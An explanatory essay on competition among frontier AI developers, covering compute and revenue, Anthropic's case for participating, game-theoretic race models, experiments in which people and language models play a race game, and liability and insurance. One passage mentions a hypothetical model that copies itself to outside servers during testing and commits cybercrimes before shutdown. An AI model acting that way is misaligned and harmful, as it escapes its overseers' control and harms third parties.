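# The race between AI developers: taking part to make it safer, or refusing to take part

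## What is the AI race, and what choice does a cautious developer face?

The AI race is the competition among a small number of companies to build the most capable general-purpose AI systems, which write software, do research and carry out long tasks with little supervision. Governments also compete, especially those of the United States and China, but companies train the models. Several of the people who run these companies say the technology could cause a catastrophe and that competition pushes them to move faster than is safe.

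Many outside experts share the worry. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 272 experts, who rated 24 kinds of AI risk in late 2025. "Competitive dynamics", the survey's term for a race that makes the release of unsafe systems more likely, tied for the highest average severity, at 3.49 out of 5. On average, the experts gave it a 16.6% chance of causing catastrophic harm within five years if companies and governments carried on as usual. These figures summarize opinion, and "catastrophic" meant more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, which is well short of extinction.

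A developer that takes the danger seriously can respond in two broad ways. It can participate, which means building frontier AI, with compromises, to influence how the technology is built. Or it can abstain, which means declining on principle to build, release, sell or work on something, even if others will.

### Who is racing, and for what

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose models of its time. The five with the most computing power, or "compute", are American. The estimates below come from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), which gives each company's compute as an equivalent number of Nvidia H100 chips.

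| Developer | Models | Compute in use, December 2025 | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | Claude | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | Muse | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | Grok | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

The figures are a year old, and the order may have changed since. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) also counts a company with fewer chips as a frontier developer if it is globally competitive in capability, and gives the leading Chinese laboratories as an example. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* puts the AI revenue of China's six leading AI firms at about a tenth of that of OpenAI and Anthropic combined. The gap in capability looks narrower. On Epoch's index of hacking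 ability, the best model that anyone can download, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, matches the best closed models from six or seven months earlier.

AI developers compete most visibly for customers. Anthropic took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026 against OpenAI's $10 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026), and it receives 55% of what businesses spend on calling language models from their own software. OpenAI still leads among consumers. Customers can also switch developers quickly. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*, relays a report that OpenAI's annualized revenue stayed at about $50 billion for two months, some 20% below the company's own expectations, partly because its newest model got a cool reception. These are leaked figures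 on an informal measure, but they suggest that a developer has little time to recover from a weak release.

Capital matters because compute is expensive. Primack (2026) explains in *Anthropic files for its IPO* that AI companies need more investment because their spending is outpacing even their very large revenue. Anthropic's position shows that a company can need capital even when it is not currently losing money. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the company's filing to sell shares to the public, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) notes that Anthropic had $131 billion on hand and positive cash flow in the first half of the year. It had also committed to roughly $800 billion of compute. In November it raised another $119.5 billion from the public and a group of technology companies.

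Chips are scarce as well as costly. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported in April that the industry could not buy enough compute to meet demand, even with record spending. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of the hardware they use, sometimes from competitors. SpaceX leases capacity to both Anthropic and Google. Google, in turn, sells computing power to its competitor Anthropic and owns part of the company. Milwaukee Sun's *Anthropic prices IPO at USD 83 per share* puts the stakes that Google and Amazon hold in Anthropic at more than $100 billion.

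AI developers also compete for staff. Meta hired one engineer away from Apple with a pay package of more than $200 million, which Felstead (2025) cites in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*. Meta also invested $14.3 billion in the data company Scale AI and brought in its chief executive to lead Meta's AI effort, according to Axios' *Musk and Zuck make AI comebacks* (2026). Google lost its chief scientist over the same period.

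The last prize is being first, and its value is disputed. An investment strategist told Axios that a company can succeed without the highest-performing model because many users now choose on price. By contrast, Mowshowitz interprets Anthropic's filing to mean that the company's core business plan is recursive self-improvement, or AI that builds the next generation of AI, and that it expects to lose to its rivals if it does not get there. If that is right, a small lead over the second-placed developer, in capability or time, could grow by itself, and that developer would have reason to fear never catching up. So far, leads have not grown this way. In August 2026, SpaceX's Grok 4.6 scored about level with OpenAI's best public model, a result Axios thought would have been hard to imagine a year earlier.

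### Why a developer that fears the technology builds it

Anthropic is the clearest case of a company that warns about the dangers of its own product. According to Nolan (2026), *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, the company tells investors in its prospectus that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. Companies have legal reasons to list every conceivable danger in a prospectus, so the warning alone is weak evidence of what anyone at Anthropic believes. Mowshowitz thinks the prospectus downplays the danger.

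Anthropic explains its decision to build powerful AI by arguing that the technology will arrive whether or not it takes part. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company's models should behave, calls the decision "a calculated bet" that it is better to have developers who care about safety at the frontier. Dario Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, adds that not building AI would deprive people of its benefits, including cures for most major diseases, or leave it in the hands of authoritarian powers, but that building it too fast would be reckless. He describes Anthropic's course as a middle way and calls its aim a "race to the top", in which one developer's safety practices put pressure on its rivals to match them. The opposite is a race to the bottom, in which each developer cuts safety because its rivals might.

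Another explanation is commercial. Felstead points out that, whatever their public commitments, these are private companies with an incentive to beat their competitors and gain market share. Both explanations can be true, so it is hard to tell from outside which one drives the companies' decisions. Anthropic's legal form is consistent with either. The company's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a public benefit corporation, whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people the company affects and a stated public purpose. This structure allows the company to give up profit for safety but doesn't specify how much.

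### Two games

Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, offers a simple model of the problem. Two developers, A and B, can each hold back, accepting delay for the sake of safety, or race. The numbers below are invented for illustration, and each measures how good an outcome is for one developer overall, including its share of any disaster. If both hold back, they get 4 each, and if both race, they get 2 each. A developer that holds back while the other races gets 0.

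Finally, suppose a developer gets 5 by racing against a rival that holds back, because the winner takes most of the market. In each cell, A's payoff comes first.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 4, 4 | 0, 5 |
| **A races** | 5, 0 | 2, 2 |

If B holds back, A gets 5 by racing and 4 by holding back. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 0 by holding back. A therefore does better by racing whatever B does, and B can reason the same way. Both race and get 2 each, although they would get 4 each if both held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

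An equilibrium is a set of choices from which no player can gain by changing only its own choice. The only equilibrium in this table is for both developers to race. A developer that then stops by itself falls from 2 to 0, so neither stops. If both hold back, either can rise from 4 to 5 by racing, so mutual restraint does not last unless something outside the game enforces it.

Now suppose the payoff for racing against a rival that holds back is only 3, perhaps because the careless winner endangers itself along with everyone else, or because customers and governments punish it.

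| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

A developer still does better by racing if its rival races (a payoff of 2 rather than 0), but it now does better by holding back if its rival holds back (4 rather than 3). This is called an assurance game, and it has two equilibria, one where both developers hold back and one where both race (leaving aside players who choose at random). Which one they reach depends on what each developer expects the other to do.

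Let *p* be A's estimate of the probability that B will hold back. Holding back is then worth 4*p* to A on average, and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*, so holding back is better when *p* is above two thirds. In the first table, the prisoner's dilemma, holding back is also worth 4*p*, but racing is worth 2 + 3*p*, which is higher at every possible probability. Reassurance about a rival's intentions can therefore change A's better choice in the assurance game but not in the prisoner's dilemma.

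More rivals make assurance harder to get. Suppose A faces four other developers, as each company in the list of five does, and one of them racing is enough to cancel the benefit of the others' restraint. A must then be two-thirds confident that all four will hold back. If their decisions are independent, A must be about 90% confident in each one.

Either table could describe the actual race. Felstead quotes a 2019 paper by Amanda Askell and colleagues, *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, which defines a race to the bottom as a situation where all would gain from cooperating but each "believes it is in their interest to defect". Both tables fit this definition. The belief is always correct in the first table, but in the second it is correct only for a developer that has good reason to doubt that the others will cooperate. Companies' own statements don't settle the question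 either. Mowshowitz concludes from Anthropic's filing that the company will not slow down on its own and wants the whole industry to do so together, which would be a sensible position in either game. Amodei's race to the top is partly a bet that the payoffs can be changed. If safety wins customers, a developer gains less by racing carelessly against a careful rival, and the first table turns into the second.

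Real developers also choose repeatedly, and they can choose how far to take part. The payoffs in these tables are assumed, whereas formal race models derive them from assumptions about speed and safety.

### Between full participation and full abstention

"Race" and "hold back" are also too coarse to describe companies' options. The most complete way to abstain is never to found a company. Amodei and the other founders of Anthropic could have left OpenAI without starting another company, but in 2021 they set up a competitor.

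A company can develop AI without working at the frontier, by training only models weaker than those others have already released. Meta's cheap models suggest that this approach can be profitable, although Meta adopted it to compete on price and is trying to catch up with the leaders.

Pausing training targets the process that produces new capabilities. Felstead lists, as one possible form of cooperation, an agreement between developers to stop training if a model crosses certain safety thresholds. Amodei proposes a milder measure, "pacing", which means slowing the growth of capabilities so that safety work can keep up. He says explicitly that this does not mean halting training.

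Withholding a release is a smaller step, and in 2026 a fairly common one. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models were restricted for nearly three weeks in June because of security concerns, and that OpenAI delayed its Sol model during consultations with the government. The article puts "voluntary" in quotation marks when it describes OpenAI's delay, so this may not count as abstention on principle. A developer can also keep using a withheld model internally. Anthropic states in its prospectus, as quoted by Nolan, that its models "increasingly perform our research", so keeping a model from the public may not slow its developer much.

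A developer can refuse to serve a customer or to allow a particular use. Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for every lawful purpose, which would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. President Trump responded in February 2026 by announcing an order for the whole federal government to stop using Anthropic's products, as Nolan recounts.

Individuals can also abstain by resigning, though people can easily disagree about what a resignation means. When an interviewer asked Amodei about the danger of AI in September 2026, he said that Jacob Coxon, who had recently resigned, was not mainly worried about Anthropic. Coxon disavowed that account almost immediately, according to *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026), a critical essay by the AI safety researcher Nate Soares, who posts as So8res.

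An AI developer can refuse to compete on one point while competing on all the others. Anthropic, for example, turned down the Pentagon's terms in a year when its spending on compute was growing about fourfold annually, faster than OpenAI's, by Epoch AI's estimate. People disagree about whether Anthropic's strategy of combining the two does more good than staying out of the race.

Defenders of taking part claim that others will build powerful AI anyway, so having a cautious developer at the frontier makes the outcome safer, even counting the compromises it makes. Critics claim that its presence speeds up the race and that its compromises destroy the norms it meant to protect.

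## Why would developers cut safety if none of them wants a disaster?

Formal race models show how competition can tempt developers to cut safety even when they all fear a disaster. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known of these models, which is simple enough to work through in full.

### The leader's problem

In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, *c*, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI then works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster, whatever precautions the other teams took.

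A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI succeeds and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. If a rival's AI succeeds, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At *e* = 0, a team doesn't mind who wins. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) explains that at *e* = 0.4, a team regards a rival's success as 40% as bad as a disaster. Even at *e* = 1, a team regards the two as equally bad, so no team in the model prefers a disaster to a rival's success.

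Suppose that all the teams know each other's capabilities and that the leader is ahead of the runner-up by Δ. The leader chooses safety *s*. The runner-up can still win if it cuts its own safety to just below *s* − Δ. Its AI would then work with a probability of just under *s* − Δ, so that is what winning is worth to it. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − *e*)*s*. The runner-up therefore has no reason to undercut as long as

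*s* − Δ ≤ (1 − *e*)*s*, which simplifies to *s* ≤ Δ/*e*.

The leader wants as much safety as it can have without losing the race, so it chooses *s* = Δ/*e*, or complete safety (*s* = 1) if Δ/*e* is 1 or more.

For example, suppose the leader's capability is 0.8, the runner-up's is 0.6, and enmity (*e*) is 1. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.3, the runner-up could win with a level just under 0.1. That would give it a nearly 10% chance of success, which is better than the zero it gets from losing. To prevent this, the leader has to lower its safety level to 0.2, which leaves an 80% chance of disaster. If enmity were 0.5, the leader could choose a safety level of 0.4, and if enmity were 0.2 or below, it could choose complete safety.

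The leader in this example accepts an 80% risk because any more caution would let a team that takes even fewer precautions win the race. Anthropic gives similar reasoning for building frontier AI. In the model, this reasoning is correct for each team separately, but when every team follows it, they all end up facing a disaster that none of them wants.

The average risk depends on how large the lead tends to be. If each team's capability is a random number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, the *n* capabilities divide the range into *n* + 1 gaps with an average size of 1/(*n* + 1). The lead is one of those gaps. At full enmity, safety equals the lead, so expected safety is also 1/(*n* + 1), or a third for two teams and a sixth for five.

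The formula in the paper is consistent with this. Armstrong and colleagues let capabilities range from 0 to a maximum, μ, and find that the probability of disaster is 1 − μ/(*e*(*n* + 1)) when μ is no greater than *e*. When μ and *e* are both 1, the probability is 67% for two teams and 83% for five.

A larger μ means that skill matters more in the race and skimping on precautions matters less, which always lowers the risk. As μ approaches zero, the only equilibrium is to take no precautions. The paper's practical suggestion is to steer research toward technical approaches in which cutting corners gives a team little advantage.

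### When more information raises the risk

In the paper's model, if no team knows any capabilities, even its own, each team has a 1/*n* chance of winning. Suppose one team then lowers its safety, *s*, by a tiny amount, ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning rather than losing is worth *se* to it, so it gains ε*se*/μ. It also loses ε/*n*, because it would have won 1/*n* of the time anyway and its AI is now less safe. The gain and loss balance when *s* = μ/(*en*). If that number is 1 or more, the teams choose complete safety.

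The table below applies the paper's formulas to capabilities between 0 and 1. Each figure is the probability of disaster.

| What each team knows | 2 teams, *e* = 1 | 5 teams, *e* = 1 | 2 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 5 teams, *e* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No capabilities | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own | 67% | 83% | 56% | 72% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

In every column, the race is safest when teams know nothing about their positions, and Armstrong and colleagues find that this holds generally. A team that knows a rival is just behind cuts safety because it can tell that the cut could decide the race, while a team without that information can't tell whether it would.

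When enmity and μ are both high, the risk is greatest if teams know everyone's capabilities. With two teams, *e* = 1 and μ = 2, the risk is zero if teams know nothing, 33% if they know only their own capabilities and 42% if they know everyone's. In the two right-hand columns, however, teams that know everyone's capabilities are safer than teams that know only their own. The paper notes this exception for low enmity and low μ, but its abstract goes too far in stating that danger rises the more teams know about each other.

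Frontier developers are probably closer to full information than to ignorance. They release models every few months, and outsiders score them on the same benchmarks within days. Leads can also be small, as Grok's recent catch-up showed. If *s* = min(1, Δ/*e*) were exactly true, two level developers with any enmity would take no precautions. But real developers spend money on safety, delay some releases and refuse some customers. The model must therefore be wrong or incomplete, and one possible omission is the market for safe products.

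In the model, adding teams increases the risk when teams know either every team's capabilities or none, not even their own. When they know only their own capabilities and μ is high, extra teams can reduce the risk, because the winner is then unlikely to be a weak team taking desperate risks. All the teams have the same preferences, so the model doesn't directly show what an unusually cautious entrant would change, which the next section discusses.

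### Enmity and shared risk

Enmity between developers is easier to influence than the size of a lead. To reduce it, Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust, sharing technology and merging projects. Bova and colleagues study a "windfall clause", under which developers promise to donate a large share of any enormous profits from AI. This narrows the gap between winning and losing the race, because the winner keeps less of the profit.

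In this version of the model, suppose enmity starts at 1, the winner gives away half the prize, and every team considers the donation 40% as bad as a disaster. Effective enmity falls to 0.625, so a leader with a lead of 0.2 can raise its safety level from 0.2 to 0.32. This assumes the winner keeps its promise, which might be hard to enforce against a company that had just built the world's most powerful technology.

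Enmity could be much higher between governments than between companies. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials could come to tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable. Amodei's argument that abstaining might leave AI in the hands of authoritarian powers also assumes a high *e* toward those powers. That may be a reasonable view of them, but the model implies that a developer with high enmity will accept more risk whether or not the enmity is justified.

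Developers may also cut safety because each bears only part of the risk it creates. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to separate this cause from the contest for the prize. In Gan's model, developers choose how much of their compute to use for making AI more capable, which determines their speed. A catastrophe at any one developer destroys what all of them have at stake, but each counts only its own loss, so with three developers, each ignores about two thirds of the harm it adds by going faster.

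Gan considers the period between AI that automates machine learning engineering and AI that surpasses top human scientists in every field. In Gan's calculation, three racing developers get through this period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If a common rule set their research spending at the level best for them jointly, they would take 69 months, and the chance would be 4.1%. The calculation counts only the developers' own losses, so by this account they race much too fast even for their own interests.

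These figures illustrate a mechanism and are not a forecast. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and then adjusted the strength of the contest until three developers would choose to go that fast. The model can therefore show what would have to be true for developers to race at this speed, but not that they will.

At the racing pace, one more month of delay would lower the cumulative hazard (the monthly risks added up) by 0.083. Impatience and partial exposure to the risk can explain why a developer would refuse to wait a month for a reduction of up to 0.0075, about a tenth of that, so the contest for the prize has to explain the rest. Gan removes the two causes in both possible orders and finds that the contest accounts for an average of 65% of the extra catastrophe risk. The share falls to 44% if the chance of catastrophe at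 full speed is 25%.

### How unsafe practice spreads

Both of these models assume that developers calculate their best move. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) instead uses evolutionary game theory, in which players tend to copy whichever strategy has been most successful. It simulates 100 developers who race each other in pairs over many rounds.

In each round, a developer plays SAFE or UNSAFE. Playing SAFE subtracts *k* from its payoff and moves it forward at speed 1. Playing UNSAFE subtracts nothing and moves it forward at speed *v*, which is greater than 1. The two developers share a benefit, *b*, in proportion to their speeds. An UNSAFE developer has a probability *q* of being found out, in which case it earns nothing that round. The table shows the row player's average payoff for one round.

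| | Rival plays SAFE | Rival plays UNSAFE |
|---|---|---|
| **SAFE** | *b*/2 − *k* | (1 − *q*)*b*/(*v* + 1) + *qb* − *k* |
| **UNSAFE** | (1 − *q*)*vb*/(*v* + 1) | (1 − *q*²)*b*/2 |

With *b* = 4, *k* = 1, *v* = 1.5 and no chance of being found out (*q* = 0), SAFE earns 1 against a SAFE rival and 0.6 against an UNSAFE one, while UNSAFE earns 2.4 and 2. If *q* rises to 0.5, SAFE earns 1 and 1.8 against the same rivals, and UNSAFE earns 1.2 and 1.5. SAFE is then the better reply to an UNSAFE rival, because the SAFE developer takes the whole market whenever inspectors catch the other.

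The first developer to finish also wins a large prize. A developer that always plays UNSAFE faces a probability, *r*, of a setback that wipes out everything it has earned, and one that plays UNSAFE half the time faces half that risk.

If the finish is near, the prize outweighs the earnings from individual rounds. The payoffs below are in units of the prize divided by the number of rounds a SAFE developer needs to finish. Two SAFE developers tie and get 1/2 each. An UNSAFE developer racing a SAFE one gets (1 − *r*)*v*, because if it escapes the setback, it wins the whole prize and wins it sooner. The SAFE developer gets almost nothing. Two UNSAFE developers get (1 − *r*)*v*/2 each.

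Developers as a group do better when everyone is SAFE if 1/2 is greater than (1 − *r*)*v*/2, which means *r* > 1 − 1/*v*. But SAFE spreads by imitation only if it does better than UNSAFE in a population split evenly between the two. That requires 1/2 to be greater than (1 − *r*)*v* + (1 − *r*)*v*/2, or *r* > 1 − 1/(3*v*).

At *v* = 1.5 the two thresholds are 33% and 78%. Between them, unsafe practice takes over even though all the developers would be better off being careful together. Han and colleagues call this range the dilemma zone, and it includes both of the games described earlier. The race is a prisoner's dilemma from 33% to 67% and an assurance game from 67% to 78%. In the assurance game, imitation still favors UNSAFE because careful developers lose so badly against careless ones.

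Adding competitors widens the dilemma zone, because a larger group is more likely to include at least one developer that cuts safety, and that developer then wins. In a long race, the prize is far off, and the outcome depends more on the chance of being caught cutting safety than on speed.

Han and colleagues argue that regulators should leave unsafe development alone below the lower threshold, because it benefits the developers on average. "Welfare" in the model means the developers' own payoffs. If the public bore some of the harm, it would have reason to set the threshold elsewhere.

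### Experiments with people and language models

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) turned this model into an online game for people. Each participant played a company racing one other company. In every round, each player chose either Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps. The payoffs for each round were the 1, 0.6, 2.4 and 2 given above. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each further round.

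The company in front at the end won 100 units of experimental money, and companies that tied split the prize. Each winner then risked a setback that would make it lose everything. The probability of a setback was a maximum risk multiplied by the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe. Of the 471 people recruited, 340 completed the experiment.

The researchers had registered their main hypothesis in advance, that people would choose Unsafe less often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%. They found practically no difference. People's general willingness to gamble, measured beforehand, didn't predict their choices either. People did take somewhat fewer risks in these two versions than in a third with a maximum risk of 10%, which the researchers added after seeing the early results.

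The rules may help explain why a maximum risk of 90% deterred people so little. In a nine-round race against a rival who always chooses Safe, a player who also always chooses Safe ties and earns 59. A player who chooses Unsafe just once finishes half a step ahead and takes the whole prize, earning about 99 on average after accounting for the 10% risk. Even a severe penalty for always choosing Unsafe therefore leaves a strong temptation to choose it once.

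The findings in the paper's title come from exploratory analyses, which the researchers devised after their registered hypotheses had failed. The strongest pattern was that players imitated their rivals. Among players who had just chosen Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe next were about 1.8 times as high when the rival's last choice had been Unsafe. Players who were behind also chose Unsafe more often than players who were ahead, provided that both had chosen Safe in the previous round.

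The evidence that falling behind leads players to take more risks is weaker than the title suggests. The effect is barely significant when the analysis accounts for players' first choices (*p* = 0.048) and not significant when it doesn't (*p* = 0.113). Among players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe rival, the estimate is that those ahead took more risks than those behind. In the type of statistical model that the researchers had registered in advance, the effects of the rival's last move and the player's position both fall just short of statistical significance (*p* = 0.057 and 0.064).

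In the experiment, a setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk and won, whereas an AI catastrophe would hurt everyone, including a careful rival. The results are therefore modest evidence that people in a race respond to what their rivals do, but little evidence of how executives would treat a risk to the whole world.

In August 2026, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, including Fernández Domingos and Han, repeated the game with language models as the players (*Humans Are More Diverse*). People had chosen Unsafe 56% of the time over the first five rounds. The seven models' rates ranged from 17% for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano to 83% for Google's Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 at 22% and Claude Opus 5 at 33%.

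The models didn't share a strategy, and each played more uniformly than people did. For example, 95% of GPT-5-nano's races fell into three mostly safe patterns, while people's races covered all eleven patterns the researchers identified. The rival's last move best predicted Claude Sonnet 5's choices, as it did people's, but GPT-5-nano's choices depended mainly on its position in the race.

Instructions mattered far more than any of this. The researchers told some models that their company's executive was cautious and others that the executive liked risk. Moving from the most cautious description to the boldest raised the rate of Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. In races with three to five players, Unsafe play did not rise steadily with the number of players, although the payoffs and prompt lengths also changed.

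It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. The researchers tested this most thoroughly on a small model outside the main comparison, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out how a move would change the state of the race only 22% of the time. The study is exploratory and mostly shows that a language model's behavior in a race depends on which model it is and what it has been told, so it is poor evidence about how human developers behave.

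### What happens when safety sells

Safety often helps a developer win business, but all of these models treat it as a cost that brings no benefit in the market. A company that uses AI to write software or answer customers wants a system that makes few mistakes, keeps data private and follows instructions, so a developer that provides one gains customers.

In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) uses the economics of accidents to work out when competition encourages safety. The clearest case is when accidents happen often and harm the customer. For example, language models sometimes state falsehoods with confidence (known as hallucination), which discourages banks and other businesses from relying on them for important work. A developer that solved this problem would gain a large advantage, so competition gives every developer a reason to spend money on it. When products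 are close substitutes, developers may even spend more on safety than is efficient, because each improvement takes customers from rivals. This effect could be strong in AI because business customers can switch developers quickly.

A small change to the model of Armstrong and colleagues shows how much customers' demand for safe products could matter. Suppose this demand offsets a fraction, *g*, of the score a team loses through safety. The team's score becomes *c* − (1 − *g*)*s*, and the same reasoning as before gives *s* = min(1, Δ/((1 − *g*)*e*)). If demand offsets half the loss, the leader can be twice as safe, up to the maximum. If it offsets all of the loss, no team gains by skimping and every team can be completely safe. In this model, Amodei's race to the top needs a large *g*.

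But *g* is unlikely to be the same for every kind of safety. Trout argues that the market gives developers much less reason to prevent rare catastrophes. Customers can't observe that a developer has reduced a one-in-a-thousand risk to one in ten thousand, so the developer gains no reliable advantage. Many of the victims would also not be customers. Trout's example is a model that copies itself to outside servers during testing, before anyone has bought it, and commits several major cybercrimes before someone shuts it down. A developer could have an excellent reputation for reliable products and still be careless about rare catastrophes.

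Trout's evidence that developers do neglect such risks is suggestive at best. It includes press reports of rushed safety tests, OpenAI's decision to disband the team that worked on controlling superhuman AI, and a survey in which 70% of machine learning experts wanted more priority for safety research. Support was stronger when the question left out everyday problems such as biased decisions. These are anecdotes and opinions, and none measures how much developers spend on rare risks or how much would be enough. Trout works for a company that insures AI and argues that the law should require developers to buy insurance, although the company did not fund the research.

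A developer would suffer from a catastrophe too, but in the basic race model it loses only the prize. Suppose the law also made whoever caused a disaster pay a penalty as large as the prize. In the earlier example, with a lead of 0.2 and full enmity, the leader's safety would rise from 0.2 to 0.7. To beat the leader, the runner-up would have to cut its own safety to 0.5. That would give it equal chances of gaining 1 and losing 1, which is worth no more to it than losing the race.

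The penalty works only if the developer can pay it. Trout considers a bill of $20 billion, roughly the most that commercial insurers could cover for one company. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could easily pay that, but in 2025 several AI start-ups probably could not. Trout thought Anthropic might need to raise the money from investors, but it now holds several times that amount. But damages on the scale that Saeri and colleagues called catastrophic in their survey could bankrupt even a rich developer, and the worst disasters might leave no court to order payment.

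Companies in the same industry also share a reputation. After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, American nuclear operators realized that a failure by any one of them would hurt them all, so they set up a body to inspect each other's plants. AI developers might do the same before an accident, but each has a reason to leave the work of protecting the industry's reputation to the others. The nuclear operators acted only after their business had begun to suffer, and a federal regulator could take away their licenses.

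Finally, a company can fail for reasons other than an accident. Trout cites a model by the economists Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric in which a firm takes more care when a lawsuit is most likely to bankrupt it, and less care when poor profits are. For a start-up that has promised investors rapid growth, falling behind its rivals is the more immediate danger, so its owners may spend money on keeping up rather than on safety even if they want to avoid a catastrophe.

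## How could a cautious developer's presence make outcomes better?

The argument for taking part has four premises:

1. Powerful AI is coming whether or not the cautious developer builds it.
2. How dangerous it is depends on choices that its builder makes.
3. A cautious builder makes better choices than its rivals would.
4. The cautious builder's presence doesn't add more risk than it removes.

Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude makes the company's bet conditional on powerful AI "coming regardless". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that the risk depends on how developers train, test and restrain their models, and that a company that does this well can leave the world safer than if it had never existed. He rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling "a set of grim cosmic dice" with fixed odds.

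Anthropic acknowledged early on that it might also do harm. Its *Core views on AI safety* (2023) warned against a scenario in which "safety-motivated research accelerates the deployment of dangerous technologies". A critic can accept that powerful AI is coming, that care matters and that Anthropic is more careful than its rivals, and still think Anthropic should have stayed out because its participation makes everyone else go faster.

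### A break-even calculation

A cautious newcomer could cancel the benefit of joining the race by speeding it up. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of catastrophe is 30% if an existing developer builds the first powerful AI and 15% if the newcomer does, and that the newcomer has a 25% chance of being first. Without any speed-up, the overall risk if it joins is 0.25 × 15% + 0.75 × 30%, or 26.25%, which is 3.75 percentage points lower than if it stays out. If joining also leaves everyone less time for safety work, and this adds 3.75 points to the overall risk, there is no net benefit.

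Suppose the newcomer's example also leads its rivals to be more careful, which cuts their risk by 5 points, to 25%. The overall risk then falls to 22.5%, and acceleration would have to add 7.5 points to cancel the gain.

In general, joining reduces risk if acceleration adds less than

*p*(*R* − *r*) + (1 − *p*)*k*,

where *p* is the newcomer's chance of being first, *R* is the risk if a rival builds the AI, *r* is the risk if the newcomer does, and *k* is the cut in the rivals' risk. With a 25% chance of being first, the newcomer's own care and its influence on others contribute 3.75 points each. With a 10% chance, they contribute 1.5 and 4.5. A developer that will probably lose the race therefore has to justify taking part mainly by its effect on the winner.

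The gain also depends on how hard the safety problem is. In its 2023 essay, Anthropic described three possibilities. In the optimistic one, existing techniques are already largely sufficient. In the intermediate one, a catastrophe is plausible but a large scientific effort can prevent it. In the pessimistic one, nobody can control a system much more capable than people. The table assigns made-up risks to each, assuming the cautious developer has a 25% chance of being first and no influence on rivals.

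| Scenario | Risk if a rival builds it | Risk if the newcomer builds it | Gain from joining, before acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | 2% | 1% | 0.25 points |
| Intermediate | 30% | 15% | 3.75 points |
| Pessimistic | 95% | 90% | 1.25 points |

A developer's caution makes the most difference in the middle row, where Anthropic expects its research to have the most effect. In the pessimistic scenario, Anthropic said, its job would be to show that safety techniques don't work and to warn others. But it cautioned that the most pessimistic scenarios might look like optimistic ones until very powerful systems exist. A developer that intends to stop if the problem proves unsolvable may therefore find out too late.

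### Research that needs frontier models

Anthropic's original case for working at the frontier was largely about research. The company gave four reasons why studying small models would not be enough. Many serious problems might appear only in systems close to human ability. Some safety methods work only on large models. One is debate, in which AI systems argue against each other to help a person judge an answer. Researchers also need to see how safety properties change as models grow. Finally, if large models turn out to be very dangerous, proving it will probably require experiments on them.

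These are good reasons for researchers to have access to powerful models, but a researcher doesn't have to build a model to study it. Anyone can download Chinese models that are only about half a year behind the leaders, at least in hacking ability. In 2023, a model half a year behind the frontier was far below human ability at most work. Today such a model is probably capable enough to show many of the problems that worried Anthropic.

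Outsiders can also get access to the newest models by working inside a company. Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, outside assessors who have roughly the same access as an employee. But they check a company's safety practices, which is a narrower task than running a research program on its best models.

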